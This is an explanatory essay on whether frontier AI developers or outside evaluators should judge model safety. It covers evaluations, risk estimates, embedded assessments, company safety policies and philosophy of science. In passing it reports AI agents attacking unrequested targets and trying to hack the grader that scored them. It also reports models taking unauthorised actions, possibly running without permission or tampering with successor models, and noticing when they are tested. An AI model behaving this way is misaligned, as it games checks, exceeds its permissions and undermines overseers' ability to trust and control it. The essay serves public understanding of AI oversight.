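# Who should judge whether frontier AI systems are safe: developers' own scientists or outside evaluators

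## What is being judged when someone calls an AI system safe?

A frontier AI system is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. "General" means that the same system can do many different things, such as write software and answer questions about biology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risk predate such systems and were written for narrower ones. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train frontier systems. The company that trains a system, its developer, also decides how to use it and when to release it, and mostly decides for itself whether it is safe. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside specialists look much more closely at their work. People now disagree about whether a developer's own scientists can be the sole judges of safety, partly because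 they use the word "safe" to mean several different things.

AI can cause many kinds of harm, from biased output to fraud, but the argument over who should judge its safety is mostly about the severe kinds. Someone might use a system to help make a biological weapon or hack critical infrastructure. A system might also act against its developer's intentions, which researchers call misalignment. If nobody can then stop it, they call that loss of control. Both kinds of harm can happen before a public release, because developers use their newest models inside the company first. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a group that tests models for covert misbehaviour, writes that a misaligned model at that stage might start running somewhere in the company without permission, or tamper with the model that will replace it.

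In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He grants that the damage was minimal but worries about a more capable swarm with the same inclinations. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz credits the companies for reporting the incidents but adds that nobody outside could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

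Much of the evidence about these risks comes from evaluations, in which researchers give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations measure what a system can do, such as how well it hacks. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying. Developers report the results in a system card, the document they publish with a new model. Their safety frameworks, which are published rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards, set out how to respond to a worrying result.

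### One model, four judgements

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Larch. The model is invented, and so are all the numbers that follow.

The developer's testers give Larch 1,000 office tasks in a sealed copy of a company network. They count 3 tasks in which it does something it had no permission to do, such as using a password it came across. Another person can check this measurement by reading the logs or running the tasks again. With so few events, the true rate in this test setting could still be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.9% (a 95% confidence interval).

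Applying the 3 in 1,000 figure to real use takes interpretation, because real tasks may last for days, the real network is connected to the internet, and Larch may have detected that the test network was a copy. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models now notice so much about their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to see how they behave when they think nobody is watching. Tests still have value. Mallen also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems, when they cheat on a task, are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it, though he had to argue for that conclusion because no test score shows it directly.

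Next comes the risk estimate: how likely is serious harm, and how bad would it be? Larch's developer wants to run 50,000 tasks a day on its own network. At 3 in 1,000 that makes 150 unauthorised actions a day. Monitoring software catches 98% of them, which leaves 3. Say that one in 10,000 of the actions that slip through ends with a hospital somewhere losing its computer systems. Then

50,000 × 0.003 × 0.02 × 0.0001 × 365 ≈ 0.11

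outages a year, or one every nine years. If Larch misbehaves five times as often in real use as it did in the test, the answer becomes one every two years or so. A sceptic will want to know where the one in 10,000 came from, and in this case somebody more or less guessed it. Estimates of rare disasters often contain a number like that.

No further test of Larch can settle whether one hospital outage every nine years is acceptable. That depends on what Larch is good for, whether running it more slowly would make outages rarer, who gains and who gets hurt, and who is entitled to accept the risk. The developer collects the revenue from Larch, and nobody has asked the patients whether they accept the risk.

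The engineer who built the test may be the best person alive at measuring what Larch does. She can probably help interpret the results too, since she knows what the sealed network left out. But she has no special knowledge of hospitals, so her opinion of the one in 10,000 is worth little, and her skill at testing gives her no authority to accept a risk on the patients' behalf. A hospital director couldn't read the logs, but he knows what happens on a ward when the computers go down, and his patients have a stake in the decision however skilled the engineer is.

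Risk managers in other fields already draw part of this distinction. In the process that Ziosi and colleagues set out, which follows an international standard, people first estimate the likelihood and consequences of a harm, which is called risk analysis. They then compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether to accept the risk or reduce it. This second step is called risk evaluation, although in AI an "evaluation" is usually a test. The criteria are set at the planning stage, before anyone has an estimate. If Larch's developer wrote down at the start that it would tolerate one outage in fifty years, then one in nine is a failure. Without a written criterion, the developer can see the estimate first and then decide that one in nine is acceptable. A criterion set by someone other than the developer is an external criterion, and much of the dispute is about whether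 there should be any.

The judgements are not completely separate. Choosing to count unauthorised actions in an office network rather than, say, bad medical advice already reflects a view of which harms matter.

### Who looks, and who decides

An internal evaluator is someone the developer employs to test the system or review its risks. Some developers also have internal challenge teams, whose job is to find fault with their colleagues' conclusions. An outside evaluator is a person or body that the developer neither employs nor controls. Governments have institutes that test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and regulators, whose powers come from law.

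| Who | What they can see | What they can decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal evaluator | Nearly everything that bears on the work, including the model during training | What to report to the executives, who decide on release |
| Internal challenge team | Much the same, plus colleagues' draft conclusions | Whether to object; the executives have the last word |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the agreement with the developer grants | What to conclude and, within the agreement, what to publish |
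| Government institute | What developers agree to show it, and what its own government knows about threats | What to advise |
| Regulator | What the law entitles it to demand | What the law lets it order, which may include stopping a release |

The row for outside evaluators covers arrangements that differ greatly in time and access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with a model called Astra before its release. According to NPR, it got four, although a voluntary standard among evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. In an embedded assessment, by contrast, outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic began one in October 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access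 to its models* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic keeps a limited contractual right to remove some information first, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

Even those six people can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model. They can influence it only through what they publish. A state can do more, though sometimes it acts only after the harm. California has sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and a court will have to decide whether he is right.

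### Testing a model, reviewing an argument, auditing a company

"Outside evaluation" can mean testing a system or reviewing the developer's argument about its risks. An outsider who tests Larch runs tasks and counts the results, roughly as the developer did, and perhaps tries harder to provoke bad behaviour. An outsider who reviews the argument may never use the model, and instead reads a document such as a safety case or a risk report (a developer's written argument about how much risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and its safeguards). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and calls them an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI does not claim to have finished any yet. A reviewer of Larch's safety case would ask where the 98% figure for the monitoring software came from,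 and whether anyone had tried to fool the software.

Apollo Research bases its whole method on this sort of review. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each one. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI. They concern subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it in use inside the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Checking these also takes some new testing, so reviewing and testing overlap in practice. Transluce, another nonprofit, will do something between the two. Its staff will spend six weeks on site examining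 OpenAI's own alignment evaluations to find out how well they capture behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

An auditor checks whether the company does what it says it does. Suppose an auditor visits Larch's developer and finds that a department running a fifth of the tasks switched off the monitoring software months ago because it slowed things down. All 30 of that department's daily unauthorised actions now go unseen, on top of the 2 or so that the software misses elsewhere. The estimate rises from one hospital outage in nine years to more than one a year. Testing Larch would not have revealed this, and neither would a careful reading of the safety case if it simply asserted that the software covered everything. Amodei has audits of this kind in mind when he writes that evaluators inside a company can check its practices "at the level of nuts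 and bolts", in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly ran tests, often on the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model. Apollo had an interest in making this argument, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its point about timing still holds, since a test just before release can't prevent something that happened months earlier. OpenAI seems to accept this. The plan it published in September, summarised in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, covers outside assessment of capabilities, critical safeguards, safety cases and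 serious misalignment incidents.

### Who holds which position

One position is that developers should judge alone, because they know their systems best, while regulators often lack the information to decide well and legislatures are slow. None of the big American developers officially holds this position any more. At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which they promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump comes closest to holding it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he praised the executives for "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies to police themselves, though his accord also encourages them to bring in outsiders. Critics cited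 by CNBC compare this approach to letting drug companies sell medicines without regulatory clearance.

Most developers now say that they judge the safety of their own systems and have outsiders check those judgments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who tell the public what they conclude. Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes Amodei conceding that, even in the hundreds of pages Anthropic does publish, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same employee-level access. Elon Musk, who leads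 xAI, replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this doesn't commit him to any specific policy.

People who agree that outsiders should check AI systems still disagree about what counts as checking. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and can choose which of its staff Apollo speaks to. Mowshowitz is glad that the assessments are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to arrange them, but he thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers,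 looks to him a lot like contracting. In September, more than 100 researchers and practitioners had already tried to set minimum standards with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that evaluators have full editorial control, receive no payment that depends on the findings, and have no other significant business with the developer.

The remaining position is that someone other than the developer should make the final decision. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for a version of this that is stricter than the arrangement Anthropic currently works under. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a certain size for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government have the power to block a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.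 He bases the proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration and wants protections against political favouritism. In Larch's case, outsiders would run the tests and report on how risky it is, and the state would decide about the hospital. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he had included testing, auditing and embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, also wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. His reason, he told NPR, is that developers currently "can almost dictate terms" to the people who evaluate them.

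## How do developers judge their own systems, and why might that be enough?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published their procedures for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use or release. At both companies, employees run the tests, other employees review the results, and executives decide. Each company also wrote the rules its executives apply and can change them.

### How Anthropic decides

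Anthropic's rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company adopted version 3 in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. The policy sets thresholds for capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping someone make a new biological weapon or greatly speeding up AI research.

A developer's staff test a new model before its release and write down their conclusions. In September 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low for Claude Fable 5.1, because the model was still well below the company's human researchers and was speeding up their work roughly in line with the existing trend. METR had also tested the model, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's.

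Anthropic also publishes a risk report on its models as a group every three to six months. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explains that these reports go further than system cards because Anthropic uses them to estimate both overall and marginal risk and to give its reasons for continuing. Marginal risk is the risk a company's models add to the risk other companies' models already create. Larch, the invented model from the previous section, causes one hospital outage every nine years. If competitors' models would otherwise do the same tasks just as carelessly, withdrawing Larch would prevent almost no outages, so its marginal risk is close to zero.

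Colleagues review these assessments. Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team, and its technical staff in general, could read the passages that Anthropic cut from the public version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. For the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also asked its own model Mythos 5 to review the assessment of misalignment, and gave it access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It was generally favourable, but it described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them, but published the report without addressing them at greater length.

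The decision then goes up to the executives. For big advances in capability, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts four parties that can veto: the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission. GovAI adds that the board and the Trust must approve whenever Anthropic goes ahead partly because the marginal risk is small.

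Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It didn't request one for the August report, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he would at a minimum request one next time. METR did review the misalignment section, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the terms let Anthropic veto publication. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

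### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

OpenAI sets its rules in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development. In both cases, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

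At OpenAI, the research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. OpenAI gave this account in August 2026 to rebut a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) includes both versions. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff then reviews whether the safeguards are good enough and can recommend release, further tests or stronger protections. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes that OpenAI did not name the group's members in the April 2025 text of its Preparedness Framework.

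OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject what the group recommends, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that a committee of the board "provides oversight". In 2024, OpenAI made Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chair of that committee, and Sam Altman left it. Someone near the top therefore has a job outside the company. But OpenAI's own staff advise on what "sufficiently" means and its executives make the final decision, so one company is responsible for both estimating the risk and accepting it.

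Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is broadly similar. The company defines "critical capability levels", tests its own models for signs of approaching them, and lets its own governance bodies decide how to respond. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023 and, according to Mowshowitz, counts the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind among that policy's successes.

### When the tests stop working

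A threshold is most useful when a developer can test whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic can largely no longer do this for AI research.

In 2025 Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research capability was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. By early 2026 its models were scoring near the maximum on most of the relevant tests. Researchers call such tests saturated because a better model can no longer score noticeably higher. In February Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached this threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

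For Claude Opus 4.6, those assessments came mainly from a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic asked them whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate that job, and therefore argued that the overall risk from automated research was very low.

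These were sensible people to ask, since they know what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does, but there were only 16 of them. Even if all 16 had said no, and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to 17% of their colleagues might have said yes (a one-sided 95% bound). A bigger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it would still only measure what staff believe about the model. If they all underestimate it for the same reason, perhaps because nobody has had time to build good tools around it, asking 200 of them would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. Anthropic didn't want to rely on these judgements alone either. It wrote the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 even though its policy didn't require a case of that kind, given its own finding that the model was below the threshold.

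The threshold in version 3 is about pace. Anthropic asks whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April 2026 it clarified that it means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and does not mean doubling the productivity of researchers. The two can come apart. Suppose coding takes up half the time of a research project and waiting for experiments to run takes up the other half. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes

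0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5 = 0.55

of the original time, so the work goes about 1.8 times as fast. The coders are ten times as productive and the project still falls short of double speed.

No test directly measures the rate of AI progress. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, observes that the company kept its rating for this risk at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Some tests still show gains. Mowshowitz reports that on an internal test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. Someone still has to judge what a 12-point gain implies for the pace of the whole field.

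On 2 November, in papers for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that it might be approaching the threshold. In a new version on 10 November, it indicated that the threshold should count as reached. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), relaying Gizmodo, explains that the policy also covers an acceleration that specialists only expect. The change may therefore reflect a reassessment of what future models will do rather than a new discovery.

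The rating for misalignment also depended on judgement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less sure of them. Senior people argued on both sides. Anthropic chose the more cautious rating, but an equally honest company with the same evidence could have kept the old one.

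### The case for insiders

A defender of self-assessment can accept all of this and still argue that somebody has to make these judgements, and that the people who built the model will make them best.

Developers know how they trained their systems. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the specific training processes behind its current models are somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment. Someone who doesn't know those processes can't assess that claim. Another example is the test material that had leaked into Anthropic's training data, one of the problems raised in Mythos 5's review. A model may score well on a leaked test only because it remembers the test, and an outsider who gets the finished model and a list of scores can't easily tell whether that happened.

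Developers also have access that most outsiders lack. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so almost nobody outside the company has worked with it. Developers can also respond quickly. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, which a regulator would probably struggle to do.

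Insiders may also be better at attacking their own safeguards. Anthropic pays members of the public to find "jailbreaks", ways of getting past the filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons. In February it set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as the hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company declared the goal met in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of public contests held between April and September. Anthropic chose the goal, built the system and graded the comparison, but the outsiders' findings were at least a real benchmark.

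Secrecy is another argument for internal review, since some details would help terrorists if they leaked. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the developer's technical staff in general could read the text cut from the Opus 4.6 report, and letting a few vetted outsiders read it too would add little danger.

One argument for letting developers judge their own systems is based on responsibility. Amodei maintains that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, including how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, it makes sense for those people to judge the results and answer for them. A developer that relies on an outside verdict can blame the evaluator when things go wrong. An evaluator who wrongly demands a delay doesn't bear the consequences.

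That is a strong case for having insiders do the measuring and much of the interpreting. Making them the sole judges also requires believing that they will notice bad news and report it even when doing so costs their employer money.

### Do insiders report bad news?

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI gave up a flagship release because of its own staff's results, which is decent evidence that its testers can report unwelcome findings and that its executives will sometimes act on them. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny, since the break-in at Hugging Face had happened only two months earlier.

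Anthropic has also accepted delays to its own work. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company told investors it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its own models caused incidents. Its decision to keep Model 2 in-house is weaker evidence of caution because, as Mowshowitz points out, the model may be specialised for internal work, or Anthropic may not want to help its competitors.

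In one revealing case, Anthropic reported its own failure. The company uses classifiers, programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones, to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's account of the August risk report, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with the models from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many without any screening that could have stopped a would-be weapon maker. Anthropic concedes that such a person could probably have been hired.

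The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer received the conversations.

Once Anthropic knew about the gap, it had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors were trying to provoke bad answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with potential dual-use information, which could serve good or bad ends, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. That is plausible, but it relies on an Anthropic model's ability to pick out the right transcripts and on people reading 92 of them.

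Anthropic didn't have to tell anyone, but it published the numbers, warned that similar undetected problems were now more likely, and said that the risk in February 2026, which it had rated "very low" at the time, had really been "low". This voluntary disclosure is strong evidence of candour.

The episode is much less encouraging as a test of whether insiders notice problems. Anthropic's February report listed real-time classifiers among the safeguards on these models when those classifiers were off for 50,000 people. Anthropic was presumably sincere, but it had not considered that risk could arise on the contractor platforms. An outsider who only read the report would have missed the gap too. Someone who went through the company's systems and checked who could talk to the models, and by what route, would have had a better chance of finding it.

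Anthropic was also slow to notice that its models had attacked real organisations during its cybersecurity tests. The earliest case dated from April 2026, and the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to the company that it went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Mowshowitz reports 141,006 instances in which a model had unintended access to the open internet. A competitor's disclosure prompted this review, just as an outside tip prompted the search in the case of the contractors' stolen key.

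### Rules that a company can rewrite

The other objection to self-assessment is that developers can change their own thresholds. By May 2026 Anthropic had published eight versions of its policy, four of them in the preceding four months, and several revisions made the rules easier to satisfy.

The most important change came with version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had earlier promised to delay development that might be dangerous. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the new policy meant the company would not stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation. It had hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or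 laws, but this had only partly happened.

There is a serious argument for continuing: if the careful company stops and the others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous models from less careful people. This is the marginal risk argument again, and it has a well-known weakness. Ten companies can each truthfully say that they add little to the risk created by the other nine, so none of them ever stops. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, though it would have had that freedom without any policy.

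Other changes came when a model was close to triggering the rule. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its safety levels by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the promised definition was missing. Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision had superseded the promise and that its policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level, although without the detailed warning signs it had originally promised. Also in May 2025, Anthropic amended the security standard for the third level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

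In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old test was whether a model could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and the new one is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. By August Anthropic's position was that its models may give such attackers significant uplift but remain below the threshold, which would have been hard to defend under the old wording. The company says the new wording tracks the danger better. Mowshowitz agrees that substitution is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking at nothing else.

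OpenAI has made a similar change. Fortune (2025) reported that it had once said it would release no model posing more than a "medium risk". Since revising its policy in April 2025, OpenAI can release a model with High capability once its leadership accepts that the safeguards are sufficient. Experts were split over the revision, and some praised its clearer risk categories.

None of this shows bad faith. Early rules contained mistakes, and some deserved to be dropped. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late because its staff wanted to do them better, and it then extended the permitted testing interval from three months to six so that nobody would have to rush. Mowshowitz argues that a company that can never relax its rules will have to avoid writing strict ones. But he objects to how easily companies can change their rules, particularly when a model is about to exceed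 a limit.

He no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects developers to change or get around a threshold when a model that seems harmless crosses it, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the line even if it technically isn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. If he is right about the thresholds, though, the public is relying much more on the good sense of a few executives than on their written commitments.

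## What does the philosophy of science say about experts who judge their own work?

University scientists routinely judge work in their own fields. Physicists, for example, referee each other's papers, hire each other's students and advise governments on which experiments to fund. Philosophers, sociologists and working scientists have argued since the 1940s about why this works when it does. Most of their answers depend on conditions that an AI company meets only in part, so the example of physicists doesn't by itself show that a developer's scientists should judge the safety of their own models.

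### Polanyi's case for self-government

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote one of the best-known defences of scientists governing themselves, *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compares scientists to people putting together a giant jigsaw puzzle. If they divide up the pieces and work separately, they get almost nowhere, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. They do better working in sight of each other, because each can see what the others have just added and look for the next piece. A manager who directed them all would limit the group to what one person can think of. Scientists coordinate the same way as people working on the puzzle together, by reading what others have published and choosing their next problem for themselves.

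Polanyi relies on scientific opinion to keep out cranks by judging a contribution's plausibility, scientific value and originality. The plausibility test can be harsh. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked couldn't find a fault in the experiments, but they didn't believe the result or think the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi thinks they lost nothing by ignoring it. He admits that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good work too, but he accepts this as necessary for keeping standards.

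Each scientist understands only a small part of science, but Polanyi argues that scientists can judge all of it together through what he calls overlapping neighbourhoods. Each scientist can judge her own specialty and some of the ones next to it, and the people in those specialties can judge a bit further still. Agreement spreads along these chains from astronomy to medicine. Polanyi describes the resulting authority as "established between scientists, not above them".

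A chain like that would help in assessing Larch, the invented model from the first section. The engineer who tests Larch can judge the work of a network security researcher. That researcher can judge the work of someone who studies how hospitals lose their computer systems, and who can understand what a hospital director says about the wards. Together they might replace the guess that one in 10,000 missed actions ends in an outage with a better estimate. But most of these people don't work for Larch's developer.

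Polanyi argues that scientists should judge science, but this gives little support to a company that wants to judge itself. His system needs scientists who can publish their results freely and who, once established, have no superior. A developer keeps much of its evidence confidential, and its scientists have managers. Polanyi knew that industrial and government laboratories were different, and he expressly excluded their research from his argument.

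Polanyi would probably have disliked a regulator who told AI researchers what to study, since he believed that outsiders can kill or mutilate the advance of science but can't shape it. His essay doesn't settle the separate question of whether a company may release a product. Márta Fehér finds his position too comfortable for scientists even in universities, because it makes truth the only measure of pure science and gives scientists a monopoly on saying what is true.

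### Weinberg's two kinds of criteria

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a large American government laboratory, published *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963) in the next issue of the journal that had published Polanyi. The National Institutes of Health's *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator* reprints the version he published a year later. In it he considered how a government should choose between whole fields, such as oceanography and high-energy physics, which scientific opinion seemed badly placed to decide. The US government's spending on research and development had risen from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962, and he expected that it would soon have to make such choices. It was relying on panels of specialists for advice, but panels of oceanographers reliably recommended more oceanography, because the "judge, jury,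 plaintiff, and defendant" were usually the same people.

Weinberg distinguishes two kinds of criteria. Internal criteria come from within a field and are about how well scientists do the work. He names two: whether the field is ripe for exploitation, and whether the people in it are competent. Only experts who know the field intimately can say. External criteria come from outside the field and are about why anyone should do the work at all. There are three of these:

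- technological merit, meaning that the research serves a technical goal worth having;
- scientific merit, which he measures by how much the field illuminates the fields around it;
- social merit, or relevance to human welfare and values.

Weinberg then graded five fields. He gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit. High-energy physics had the best people and plenty of interesting work to do, but he rated it poorly on the external criteria because other scientists learned little from it and it had essentially no bearing on human welfare. Victor Weisskopf, who then ran CERN, the European high-energy physics laboratory, had strong reason to object. *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964) shows that he disagreed with Weinberg on one important point but accepted all three external criteria.

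Weinberg gives two reasons not to rely on internal criteria alone. First, you can answer "how" questions within a frame of reference, but you can't answer "why" questions within that same frame, so even perfect technique doesn't show that the work is worth doing. Second, specialists share enthusiasms and unstated assumptions. A referee checks whether a paper follows the rules of the community he and the author belong to, but doesn't ask whether those rules are any good.

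The logical part seems right, but it shows only that some criteria must come from outside the field, not that the person who applies them must. Taxpayers, for example, can apply a tax code to themselves. One of the fields Weinberg graded was his own, nuclear energy. He admitted that he was "not unbiased" about it, and he gave it very high marks. He thought that with a tenth of the effort going into manned space flight, engineers could within 10 or 15 years build reactors that would tap enough uranium and thorium to last millions of years. Sixty years later, reactors of that type supply very little of the world's electricity. So insiders can apply external criteria to their own work, but they may be generous when they do.

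The case for outside judges therefore depends on the claim that experts are biased about their own work. The case is stronger the more those experts want a particular answer.

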